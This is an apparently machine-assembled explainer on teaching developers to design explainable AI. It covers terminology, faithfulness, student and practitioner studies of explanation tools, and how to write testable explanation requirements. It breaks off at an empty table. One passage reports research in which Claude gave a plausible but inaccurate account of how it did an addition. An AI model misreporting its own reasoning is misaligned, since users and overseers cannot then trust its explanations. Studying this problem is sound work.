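# Teaching AI Developers to Build Explainable Systems from the Design Stage

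## What it means to explain an AI system, and when in development the choice is made

An AI system is explainable when the people who build it, use it or live with its decisions can find out why it produced a particular output. Explainability is the degree to which a given audience can do this. It matters most where a system helps to decide something important about a person, such as a loan or a diagnosis. Developers can add some explanations to a finished system, but others depend on much earlier choices about the kind of model, how to train it and what records the system keeps as it runs. Teaching developers to build explainable systems from the design stage means teaching them to recognise those choices while they can still change them.

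Interpretability is narrower, and refers to how well a person can understand the way the model computes its outputs. The model is the component that turns an input into a score, a category or a piece of text. The system also includes the data that feeds the model, the software around it and the screen that displays the result. Transparency is broader, and concerns how much an organisation discloses about a system and how it was developed. A bank can publish a full account of its training data and still not know why its model refused a particular applicant.

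### Three words without settled meanings

Some documents use these words differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, says that transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what that means to the user. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper that draws on work with the Canadian AI industry, reverses the last two, giving "how" to interpretability and "why" to explainability. A developer who learned the words from one document could easily misread a requirement written by someone who learned them from the other.

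Practitioners do not agree on what the terms mean either. Of the 15 people from industry and academia interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 treated explainability and interpretability as interchangeable, and 10 tied interpretability to the model's inner workings. The sample is small and covers one branch of the field, but the research literature has the same split. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) attributes the differences to the intuitions of separate disciplines rather than to any shared theory.

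According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a paper on AI that analyses tissue samples, the distinctions matter when a team must document its validation evidence, when researchers compare methods across studies, and when a clinical or regulatory reviewer asks what a claim about a model means. In other situations, a developer probably does better to ask what people want to know than to argue over the label.

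The most workable definition for a developer comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Their *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) notes the "terminological inconsistency", adopts explainability as the umbrella term, and defines it as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for a system's behaviour. Specifying an audience is useful because it gives a team something to test, such as whether a loan officer can find out why the system refused an application, whereas nobody can test whether a system is explainable in general.

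*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares rival definitions and also ends with one that includes a target group. Its running example is a smart coffee machine. The machine's owner tries several times to order a coffee, gives up, and later receives a notification on his phone. The phone app explains the coffee machine, so the system that explains and the system being explained need not be the same. The owner, a maintenance worker and a software developer would each need the app to give a different explanation.

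### From written rules to trained models

In a traditional program, a programmer writes each step. If a bank's program refuses everyone below a certain income, anybody who can read the code can find the line responsible. Most current AI uses deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model learns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. A neural network passes data through layers of small processing units, connected with strengths set by numbers called weights. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and there may be no rule in the ordinary sense, only a very large set of numbers that work together.

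The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes for each input. In a model that processes images, activations in the first layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and activations in deeper layers to faces or whole objects. A researcher who has the weights can print every activation, but working out what the numbers represent is much harder. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its Claude models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

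Discussing explanations of language models requires two more terms. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word; the model takes in text as a string of tokens and writes its output one token at a time. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model worked through the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The longer text gives a reader more to check, but the first model also gave a fluent reason for each line of the riddle, even though its answer was wrong.

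AI systems could explain their conclusions early in the field's history because the first to do so ran on written rules. MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, identified likely infections and suggested treatments. When users asked "why" or "how", it displayed the chain of rules behind its conclusion, as *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) recounts. The motive was partly practical. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected both experts and non-experts to accept such a program more readily if it could explain its actions. But according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), MYCIN could present a rule but held no representation of why the rule was correct, and William Swartout and William Clancey both analysed the limits of such explanations in their 1979 dissertations. A successor, NEOMYCIN,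 added explicit problem-solving strategies. Learned models then replaced hand-written rules across most of the field, so most systems no longer had a readable chain of rules to display. Researchers turned to methods that explain a finished model from the outside and, more recently, to studying the activations inside language models. Language models can again give reasons in plain English, but nothing guarantees that those reasons come from the computation that produced the answer.

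### Kinds of explanation

The final draft of the ISO/IEC standard calls an explanation "local" if it describes how a model reached a single prediction and "global" if it describes how the model reaches its predictions in general. A bank's risk committee may want a global explanation, such as a list of the factors that drive lending decisions. An applicant wants a local one, and the committee's list is a poor substitute. Income may be the most important factor across fifty thousand applications but have played no part in the refusal of someone who missed two payments last spring.

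Explanations also differ in where they come from. An inherently interpretable model has a structure that a person can read as the reason for its output, such as a short table that awards points for income and payment history. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. Developers often call a model they cannot read a "black box", and the ISO/IEC draft separates two meanings of that term. A model is a closed box if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an opaque box if its structure is unreadable even to people with full access. Publishing a large language model's weights opens the closed box, but the model remains opaque because, according to the draft, millions of parameters are not usually intelligible.

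Post-hoc explanations and chains of thought can both be wrong about the model they describe. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the output, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to its reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, Anthropic researchers had Claude add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, then asked how it had reached 95. Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, and a reader who saw only that reply would have had no reason to doubt it. But when the researchers traced the computation, they found two parallel paths, one that approximated the sum and one that determined its last digit. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it cannot rule out other paths.

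The ISO/IEC draft makes a related distinction between a "rationale", which identifies what did affect a decision, and a "justification", which identifies what would have been enough to reach it, whether or not it played any part. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, and her income is also below the bank's published minimum. "Your income is too low" would be a sound justification but an unfaithful explanation. If she accepts it and reapplies once she earns more, the model may refuse her again because of her postcode.

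### Who asks, and what they ask

In their review of 100 articles, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that earlier surveys also sort explanations by the question they answer: why, why not, what if or how to. Which question comes up depends largely on who is asking. The ISO/IEC standard lists more than ten kinds of stakeholder, from data providers to regulators. Four audiences are enough for most design decisions, and the bank again serves as the example.

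| Audience | A question this audience asks | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Is the model relying on a quirk of the training data? | Access to the model and many test cases |
| Operator, such as a loan officer | Should I rely on this recommendation? | An account of this one output, and of where the model tends to fail |
| Affected person | What would have to be different for me to get the loan? | The changes that would alter the output, in everyday language |
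| Auditor | How did the bank check the model before deployment? | Records from the time of the check |

The answer to the auditor's question is in an organisation's records and procedures, so analysing the model won't provide it. *Explainability by design* (Moreau and Huynh, 2022) lists the question among those a good explanation facility should handle, along with whether the user consented to the processing of their data and how to correct data that is wrong. Those answers also come from records and procedures, and a developer who thinks of explainability only as a property of models will not have built anything to hold them.

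### The stages of development and the choices that are hard to undo

Moreau and Huynh argue for planning explanations into a system instead of adding them afterwards. Adding them later sometimes works, because a team that still has its model and data can run many post-hoc methods at any time. The argument for starting early is that a team cannot recover some things later, or can do so only at great expense. The stages below often overlap in practice, and different companies may carry out different stages.

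*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) sets out a procedure in which technical design starts only once the explanation requirements are available, because engineers build the explanation software from them. It is important to decide at this stage whose questions the system must answer. A bank that plans only for its own staff may discover, once applicants start asking, that its model depends on inputs no applicant could recognise or change. Engineers treat explainability as a quality of software, and *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) holds that how a team formulates such a quality requirement strongly influences whether developers can implement, test and maintain the result. For some uses, the law already sets some of the explanation requirements.

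While collecting data, the team decides whether to record where each item came from. NIST recommends maintaining the provenance of training data, partly so that developers can attribute a system's decisions to particular subsets of it. Recording this takes little effort at the time. After a team has merged several sources, removed duplicates and corrected errors, it may be unable to tell which record came from which source.

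The choice of model type determines whether people can read the model's reasoning directly or must depend on post-hoc methods. The team then builds its tests, screens and approvals around that model, so changing it later means redoing much of this work. For language models, the choice of supplier also matters, because some release the weights for download while others offer the model only through an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Developers who build on such an interface cannot inspect the model's activations, even if researchers invent better tools for doing so.

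The expense is most visible in training. Bengio and colleagues report that the first stage of training a general-purpose model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Few developers do this. Many more adapt an existing model, and their main choice is whether to reward only the correct answer or the reasoning text too. Either choice shapes the text that users later read as an explanation, and a team that changes its mind has to train again. The cost varies widely. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly spent only about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model, partly with reasoning text from its own R1 models.

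Next the team connects the model to other software, such as a search tool or a content filter, and decides what the system will log. The log might include the exact input, the documents the search tool returned and the model version. Rerunning a case is an unreliable substitute for a log, because a general-purpose model can give different outputs for identical inputs. If the system did not store the retrieved documents, an investigator may never learn that one was out of date.

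The team needs to set aside some cases for testing, and decide what would count as a failed explanation, before it starts refining the explanations. This is easy to overlook, but cases that developers have already used to refine the explanations can no longer provide an independent check.

At deployment, the choice with the most lasting effect is which old versions of the system to keep. Developers keep updating a system after release, and complaints arrive late. If an applicant challenges a bank's refusal a year later, the bank needs the model that made the decision. If it has deleted that model, it can explain only what the current one would have done. When an outside supplier hosts the model, the supplier decides how long to keep old versions, unless the bank put a retention period in the contract before signing.

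## What developers get wrong when they explain models, and the skills this points to

In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 graduate students, most of whom had experience in data science or software engineering, to explain a medical screening tool to people such as nurses and patients. The researchers judged that most of the explanations would have baffled those readers. Other researchers have watched data scientists and programmers misread the output of popular explanation tools. Writing explanations for non-experts and interpreting these tools are different skills, so a course that teaches one may do little to improve the other.

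### The eye-screening experiments

The tool was imaginary, though similar devices are on the market. A smartphone with a special lens would photograph the retina. A model would then use the image and the patient's age and gender to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would take the device to mobile clinics and patients' homes.

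The students received retina images and a trained model so they could concentrate on the explanations. They built prototype web pages containing a global explanation, of the kind a handbook might include, and an individual explanation of one diagnosis. They also had to name their intended readers, judge whether their work complied with a written policy, give evidence for that judgement and describe what they found hard. The researchers designed the task to take about eight hours.

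The first experiment used the homework of 124 students on a course about building software with machine learning. Of all students on the course, 63% had internship, research or work experience in data science, and 51% had such experience in software engineering. Before the task they had 160 minutes of lectures, two readings and an 80-minute lab. The teaching dealt mostly with post-hoc methods such as LIME and anchors, but touched on the pitfalls of explanations and the differing needs of readers. Nobody taught the students about the disease or how clinicians speak to patients.

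The researchers randomly gave each student one of six policies. The short version was a single sentence drawn from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It called for plain-language documentation, the name of whoever was responsible for the system, and clear explanations of outcomes. The comprehensive version added specific demands, including evidence of accuracy, an account of limitations and possible misuse, and a way to report harm. It also required anything meant for untrained users to be in nontechnical language at an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old. Each version came with one of two stated purposes (preserving people's dignity, or enabling effective collaboration between humans and AI) or with none. The six groups had between 17 and 26 members. In the second experiment, another 70 students did the task under stricter enforcement of the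 policy.

To score the first experiment, the researchers wrote a coding guide with 49 dimensions, including compliance with nine of the policy's requirements. They coded every solution by hand and had a language model repeat the coding where it called for more judgement. They then reviewed each disagreement and corrected 92 of 868 labels. The researchers judged quality themselves, having interviewed makers and users of such devices, and they acknowledge that they may be harsher critics than the average user.

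### Explanations written for engineers

Almost all individual explanations (98%) marked regions of the eye image. To do this, 63% of students used anchors, which looks for parts of the input that are enough to keep the output the same. Another 19% used LIME, which approximates the model around one case with a simpler model, and 8% used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to the output. The course had taught anchors and LIME, so these figures may reflect the lab session more than the students' judgement. In the global explanations, 79% reported Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, and 59% included a confusion matrix, a table showing which grades the model mistakes for which. Only 52% described what the model was for.

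For the individual explanations, 80% of the students named medical professionals among their readers, 45% named patients, and just 3% named only technical people. Yet the researchers found that only 2% of solutions met the requirement to be clear and accessible to non-technical readers, which in the comprehensive policy included the eighth-grade reading level.

The wording of the policy made very little difference. Students given the detailed language requirements wrote no more accessibly than those given the single sentence, and the stated purpose had no significant effect on compliance. The comprehensive version led more students to describe mitigations and ways to report problems, but both remained uncommon. Almost nobody named the person or organisation responsible for the system, although every version required this in its first sentence. This may be partly because the device was fictional,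 but students could have invented a company name. Some students compared their policies with classmates', which would blur differences between the groups but cannot explain failures that all six groups shared.

The researchers also sorted the problems into four failure modes and checked whether stricter enforcement reduced them. A single solution could show more than one failure mode.

| Failure mode | How common it was | Effect of stricter enforcement |
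|---|---|---|
| The developer misunderstood the explanation method | 7% of individual and 12% of global explanations | No meaningful change |
| The reader would need expertise in machine learning | 88% of all solutions | No improvement |
| The reader would need medical expertise | 22% of individual explanations meant for patients | No significant change |
| The explanation ignored how and why people would use the tool | 66% of participants | Improvement, mainly in global explanations |

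Enforcement helped with the last of these because even students who were only ticking boxes had to write something about harms, mitigations and reporting. Plain language is harder to enforce. Some students tried to translate technical ideas but wrote long accounts of "surrogate models" or "feature importance", which patients have no use for. Others reported the model's accuracy for different groups of patients but did not tell staff to take extra care with the groups for which it performed badly.

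One of the failed explanations showed an eye divided into highlighted segments, which the text described as "indicating features most significant for the model's decision". A patient could not tell whether the highlighted areas were diseased, or whether to see a doctor. A more successful student listed the patient's details and diagnosis, then explained in a few sentences that the scan showed a serious condition in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the retina and can cause blindness. The explanation ended with "Please seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist."

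The successful text explains what the result means and what to do next, which is probably what a patient most wants to know. It contains almost nothing about why the model graded the scan as it did. The clinicians the researchers consulted would have gone further, preferring to leave out annotated images altogether or to offer reference pictures of each stage of the disease so that patients could compare them with their own. For nurses, the better global explanations gave the tool's errors as false positives and false negatives, and described its limitations and biases so that staff would know when to challenge a result. A developer who judged every explanation by how much it revealed about the model would have failed the patient's text.

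### Why the explanations failed

Abba Omar and colleagues offer two reasons, both drawn from older theories. The first comes from Linda Flower and John Hayes, who described writing as managing competing goals and observed that inexperienced writers tend to write for themselves. The students had to convey a complex system and be clear to an outsider, and when these goals conflicted, they almost always favoured the complexity, which was closer to what they knew. The second reason is a shortage of what the sociologist C. Wright Mills called the sociological imagination, the ability to relate a person's experience to the institutions and circumstances around it. Few students seem to have pictured a volunteer holding the phone in someone's home, far from a clinic.

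This account fits how the students wrote about their work. They did not describe the choice of reader or method as difficult. Most stated in general terms that they had complied, and they rarely recognised that they might need a study to show it. The researchers had not expected polished explanations after so little training, but they had expected the exercise to show students how hard the job was, and for most it did not. One student objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts".

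The experiments did not test either theory. Even imaginative people might write similar pages in eight hours of homework without access to a nurse or a patient. Laziness is a less convincing explanation, since students under stricter enforcement presumably had more reason to try but still wrote no more plainly. However, those students were in a different round of the study, so other differences between the rounds could have affected the comparison.

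Because the study took place in a classroom, its results may overstate or understate the mistakes working developers make. Working developers would usually know more about medicine, or have colleagues who did, and they would not be writing for a grade, as the students were, which may have tempted some to claim compliance. But the students had studied explanation methods more recently than most practitioners have. The researchers regard the students as representative of people early in their careers, which seems fair, but it would be rash to assume the same rates among experienced teams at a medical device company.

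### Misreading the tools

Few of the students showed obvious confusion about the explanation methods themselves, but studies that test whether developers can interpret the output of these methods have found much more trouble. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset of people's incomes, a trained model, a tool for explaining it and a printed tutorial. Six worked with a generalised additive model, an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. The other five used SHAP on a more complex model.

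The researchers had deliberately replaced the ages of 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 with 38, the average age in the dataset, to imitate an analyst who fills in missing values with the mean. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. One of the others saw the jump, admitted they didn't know the reason for it, and concluded that it "makes sense". The session contained six such issues, and the average participant caught 2.5, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as a catch. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

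The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and tools. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant on charts explaining a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two types of chart. About half did not understand the charts at all. For some participants, the researchers rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident in the model but rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. The survey could not reproduce a data scientist's normal working conditions and covered only data in tables.

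Five years later, *Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) reported similar difficulties in three online surveys. The first, which 116 people completed in full, asked about demand for explanations. People with technical backgrounds wanted fewer explanations of ordinary software than others did, but they wanted explanations of AI systems about as much. In the second, 17 computer science students and practitioners looked at examples of LIME and SHAP. About half found the tools helpful and the rest saw no immediate benefit. Two-thirds thought the tools did not help them judge how far to trust a system.

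The third survey tested whether the tools could help people find faults. Weber took a dataset of Californian house prices, replaced the median income in a quarter of the records for areas with expensive housing, and swapped the labels of two inputs, longitude and number of households. These faults were not subtle. After the swap, for example, latitude was still among the most important inputs while longitude seemed to hardly matter, which makes little sense because a location depends on both. Of the 21 participants, two found one of the faults with SHAP and one found a fault with LIME. Participants again reported high confidence in the model and a good understanding of it. The sample was small, and 14 of the 21 were students. Weber notes that LIME and SHAP give a general understanding of a model and were not built as dedicated debugging tools. That is a reasonable defence of the tools, but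 developers do use them for debugging.

Making the charts interactive did not help when Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tried it with practitioners in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, even though it might seem likely to make people slow down and explore. Experience may matter more. In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, whereas efficiency and caution guided the experts. But experience does not guarantee that someone will spot a problem. One respondent in 2020 with only two months of machine learning experience was worried by the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no "red flags" in charts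 that the researchers had scrambled.

### Six skills

The failures suggest that a developer needs six skills: understanding statistics and models, choosing an explanation method, reading its output, finding out what an audience needs, writing plainly, and testing the result. The evidence for some of these skills is much better than for others. All the experiments used models that score or classify, so applying the list to language models is an inference.

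The evidence directly supports teaching developers to read a method's output and to write plainly. When researchers set people the first task, most did it badly. In their writing, students used "kappa" and "confusion matrix" where a nurse would have recognised sensitivity and specificity, the shares of diseased and healthy eyes that the tool identifies correctly. The problem also occurs in the workplace. In interviews for *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022), experts in other subjects complained that data scientists gave them charts and performance figures with too little context. One said, "Data scientists show a regression curve and it's so normal for them."

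The skill of finding out what an audience needs is harder to isolate. The eye-screening students clearly misjudged their readers, but they had no nurse or patient to ask, so the experiments cannot distinguish a failure to ask from a failure to use the answers. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of eight practitioners at Daimler Truck who did know their product. They used standard methods for gathering, writing and checking requirements to work through the explanation needs of a driver-assistance feature. They had no shared idea of what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions they drifted towards more familiar matters such as performance and safety, and when they checked the finished requirements they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anybody. These are early findings from one company,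 but they suggest that knowing the product is not enough by itself for a team to know its audience.

The case for statistics and model knowledge rests mainly on a correlation between experience and accuracy in the 2020 survey, which cannot show that a statistics course would produce the same benefit. The knowledge would plausibly help, because someone who knows that filling in missing values with the average can create a spike has reason to be suspicious of one at exactly the average age. Technical training would also have prevented mistakes like that of the student who printed the SHAP values for only the top row of an image's pixels, as a list of numbers. But such mistakes were uncommon, and better technical knowledge alone would not have made most of the eye-screening explanations easier to read.

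The claim that developers choose explanation methods badly also rests partly on inference. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanation methods, about 70% of them academics. Asked why they had picked a particular method, 53% mentioned ease of use or good documentation, 47% its popularity, and 29% the rigorous research behind it. These answers don't prove that anyone chose badly, because a convenient method can still be a good one. There is some evidence that the choice matters. In the 2020 survey, people who used the generalised additive model read its charts more accurately, and with less mental effort, than people who used SHAP. The best method for a given reader may also be none of those in the software library, as it was for the clinicians who preferred no annotated image.

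Testing is the skill developers seem to skip most often. Among the 34 users in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 12% had run a user study, and 24% had either not checked whether their explanations were correct or assumed they were because they matched expectations. Part of the reason is lack of knowledge, since 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The research literature also has few examples to copy. The same researchers used a language model to help classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, and only 11% claimed to include a user study. These figures don't show that testing would have fixed the failed explanations. The argument for testing is that developers' own opinions have proved a poor guide. In the eye-screening experiment, the researchers agreed more often with students who said they had fallen short than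 with those who said they had complied.

Developers need to test even well-written explanations. According to *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people are likely to misinterpret easily understood explanations, even truthful ones, because they infer things the explanations never specified. A patient told in plain words which part of an eye scan affected the result might conclude that the rest of the eye is healthy, and a developer would be unlikely to discover this without asking.

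## How to write an explanation requirement that can be tested

Requirements engineers work out and write down what software has to do so that other people can build and check it. A functional requirement describes something the software does, such as calculating a credit score. A non-functional requirement describes a quality the software must have, such as security, speed or ease of use. Qualities are harder to test. A tester can see whether a score has appeared on the screen, but can't test "the system must be secure" until somebody specifies the attacks it must withstand. "The system must be explainable" has the same problem. An explanation requirement solves it by specifying who must be able to learn what about the system, when and in what form, precisely enough for a tester to check whether the system complies.

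### Explainability as a quality of software

Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, write that transparency became more important as a non-functional requirement because people increasingly depend on software being correct. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, noted that it was often unclear what people meant when they demanded explainability. They proposed treating it like other qualities by finding out what people need, specifying it and verifying the result. They hoped a standard process would eventually certify systems as explainable.

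Their definition, which Leue and colleagues compare with several later ones, leaves several details to be filled in. A system is explainable if some means can produce an explanation of a particular aspect of it, for a particular group, in a particular context. The explanation must make any representative of that group understand the aspect. Taken literally, this would fail a bank's system if one typical loan applicant remained confused, so a practical requirement has to state what proportion of the group must understand. A later definition requires only that the explanation contribute to understanding, which almost any text could do.

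*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) allows a human expert to provide the explanation instead of software, but an explanation that exists only in theory doesn't count. A bank could therefore have trained staff explain refusals by phone, provided they can find out why the model refused the caller.

In *Towards explainability as a functional requirement*, Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) want explainability to count as a function of the system rather than a quality. The disagreement probably matters little in practice, because a team needs both kinds of statement. "Refused applicants understand why" is a quality, and "the refusal screen shows the reasons" is a function that helps to achieve it. In *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues reviewed the requirements for an operating-room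 system and also found that defining the quality led to functional requirements.

### Six activities, from vision to evaluation

For *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022) reviewed 79 papers, interviewed 19 practitioners from seven companies, and identified six activities for developing such systems. The first is defining a vision, in which the team decides whether explanations would add enough value to be worth building. If so, the team analyzes stakeholders to establish who needs explanations and for what. Teams usually do this with interviews, questionnaires, scenarios and personas (invented but typical users).

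In back-end analysis, the team then compares these goals with the algorithm. It asks whether the algorithm already exists, whether people can interpret it or will need post-hoc explanations, and whether the explanations should cover single outputs or the model in general. In trade-off analysis, the team considers how explanations would affect other qualities, such as usability. It then designs the explanations, choosing between text and audio, technical and everyday language, and display before or after the event. It tests these choices on prototypes, which can be as simple as paper sketches.

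For the evaluation, Chazette and colleagues recommend comparing two mental models. During the requirements work, the designers write down how they expect people to understand the system. Later they ask users how they think it works, and any mismatch indicates a fault in the explanation, the requirement or the system. At a bank, for example, the designers might expect applicants to know that a refusal applies only to the loan they requested. If several applicants believe the bank has blacklisted them, the explanation has a gap that more detail about the model would not fill.

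The practitioners' support for these activities is weaker evidence than it seems. Each sketched a development process for a fictional company building a self-driving car. Of the 19, 16 included simple prototypes, 14 included interviews and 13 included usability tests. But the researchers had given them a list of practices that included those from the literature, so some agreement was likely. All of them worked in agile teams, which develop software in short, repeated cycles, and nobody tried the six activities on a real project. The activities are best used as a checklist of decisions.

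The checklist remains useful because back-end analysis comes before design, when the team can still change the model. *Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems* (Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto, 2026) found that researchers have concentrated on discovering and analysing needs and paid less attention to writing requirements down and validating them.

### Finding out what people need explained

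People tend to say yes when asked whether they would like an explanation (Deters, Droste and Schneider, 2024). In *Identifying Explanation Needs*, Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) describe this as a "why-not mentality", since the offer seems to have no downside. But unneeded explanations can cause stress and add to the mental effort of using a system. A bank that asked applicants whether they wanted to know how its model worked could easily end up building pages that nobody reads. Asking an open question about an imagined system avoids the automatic yes, but people then have to guess what they would have wanted.

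It is better to ask about something that has already happened. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (Droste, Deters and colleagues, 2024) asked 84 people to name the three programs they had used most recently and describe what had frustrated or confused them. The researchers identified 315 explanation needs in the answers. Half concerned how to operate the software, and only 4.8% concerned an algorithm or its output. Most of the programs were messengers, web services and other everyday software, so a bank can learn little from these proportions about refused applicants. However, they suggest that users may not be puzzled by the algorithm, the part that tends to interest developers most.

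Another option is to observe what people do. An earlier experiment provided explanations for everything in a system and recorded which ones people opened. Reading an explanation took time, so users had a reason not to open them all. However, somebody must write every explanation in advance. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for signs of confusion that software could detect, and had 66 participants describe what they did when they needed an explanation. The resulting catalogue contains 17 kinds of user behaviour, such as repeatedly entering a wrong password, and eight system events. It relies on what people remembered, so a team would have to check the signs against real use.

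*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2025) compared three ways of asking people at a German IT consulting company what they needed explained in personnel software. Interviews produced 10 to 13 distinct needs per hour of people's time, an online survey about 9, and focus groups 4 to 6. The survey produced the most needs in total, 364 from 188 usable responses, although 895 people started it. Only a few dozen needs came up in both the interviews and the survey, which is a good reason to use both.

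The same researchers also tested when to show people a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of things they might want explained. Nine interviewees who saw it from the start named 105 distinct needs. Another nine spoke freely before seeing the list and named 133. Nobody in the second group raised security or privacy until they saw the list. With nine people in each group, a few talkative interviewees could account for the difference, but letting people speak first took about as long as showing them the list from the start. The totals also don't show which needs are worth meeting.

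User reviews and complaints are another source, and they record problems people raised without prompting. Droste and colleagues point out that writing a review takes some effort, so reviews probably over-represent serious problems. Reviews can also be hard to turn into requirements. *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) compared requirements that four engineers wrote from 58 reviews of the Spotify app with another set written by ChatGPT 3.5. Eight other engineers, who did not know which set was which, generally preferred the human versions, particularly for relevance and correctness. That model is now very old, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do. Even a better model, though, could not recover what a reviewer left out, such as which screen they were looking at.

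### Ten rules for the wording

Once a team knows what people need, it has to state the need precisely. Kücherer and colleagues offer a sentence template with blanks for the addressee, the aspect to explain, the explainer and the context. They applied it to a requirement that a surgical system should log "meaningful error messages". The new version specified that a surgeon should receive explanations of errors on a screen, "in an intuitive and understandable framework". This is better because it identifies the reader and the place. But a tester still couldn't tell whether a given message passed, since "intuitive" is no easier to measure than "meaningful".

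The guideline in *From Quality Properties to Practice* addresses this kind of problem. The paper draws 24 candidate properties from the literature and checks them in interviews with three developers. Three properties that overlapped with others were removed, then 20 practitioners rated the rest, and ten made the final list.

| Property | What the writer should do |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Use precise terms and avoid words such as "fast" or "intuitive" |
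| Clarity | Write short, active sentences |
| Understandability | Use plain language and keep terms consistent |
| Verifiability | Set measurable criteria, such as times, counts or percentages |
| Readability | Keep the wording simple |
| Structuredness | Follow a template |
| Singularity | Give each goal its own requirement |
| Objectivity | Leave out judgements such as "good" or "attractive" |
| Terminological clarity | Define terms and spell out abbreviations |
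| Completeness | State the actor, the trigger, what the system does and the expected outcome |

Most of these rules would improve any requirement, and clarity, readability and understandability overlap considerably. Verifiability and completeness do most to make a requirement testable. The practitioners also ranked correctness among the most important properties, but the guideline omits it because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches what people need. It omits suitability for the audience for a similar reason. A requirement could therefore satisfy all ten rules and still describe an explanation that nobody wants. The practitioners at Daimler Truck debated wording when they should have been asking whether an explanation would help anyone, and following this guideline would not necessarily have prevented that mistake.

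A tool based on the guideline uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to draft a requirement, score it on each property and suggest corrections. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. A separate survey of 18 software developers found no significant difference between the two sets in how well formulated they were or how much they would help with implementation. In 324 comparisons of which version would be easier to implement, the developers chose the tool's 124 times and the handwritten one 107 times, and called the rest a tie.

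Six people are too few to establish how much time the tool saves. A statistical model estimated a reduction of about 34%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 57% to no reduction. Everyone also wrote by hand first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Even if the saving is real, 26 seconds is very little compared with the hours a team spends finding out what people need.

The survey of 18 developers found no difference between the two sets of requirements, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference, so the result doesn't show that the sets are equally good. The developers also judged the requirements by reading them, and nobody built anything from them. Most importantly, the participants used the guideline in both conditions, so neither study shows whether the guideline itself helps. To find out, researchers would need to have some engineers write requirements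 without it, then give all the requirements to testers and see which ones the testers could apply consistently.

The tool also missed vagueness it was supposed to catch. One of its requirements called for explanations in a mathematics app to make it "easier to understand", but didn't specify which parts were difficult or how to tell whether the explanations had worked.

### A requirement for a refused loan applicant

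Suppose a bank's first draft is "the system must be explainable". Using Kücherer and colleagues' sentence, the bank might rewrite it as "As a refused applicant, I want to receive explanations about the refusal from the bank's website when I get the decision." This specifies who gets the explanation and when, but the bank could still comply by displaying "You did not meet our lending criteria". The version below prevents that. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real bank would choose its own after talking to applicants.

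| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
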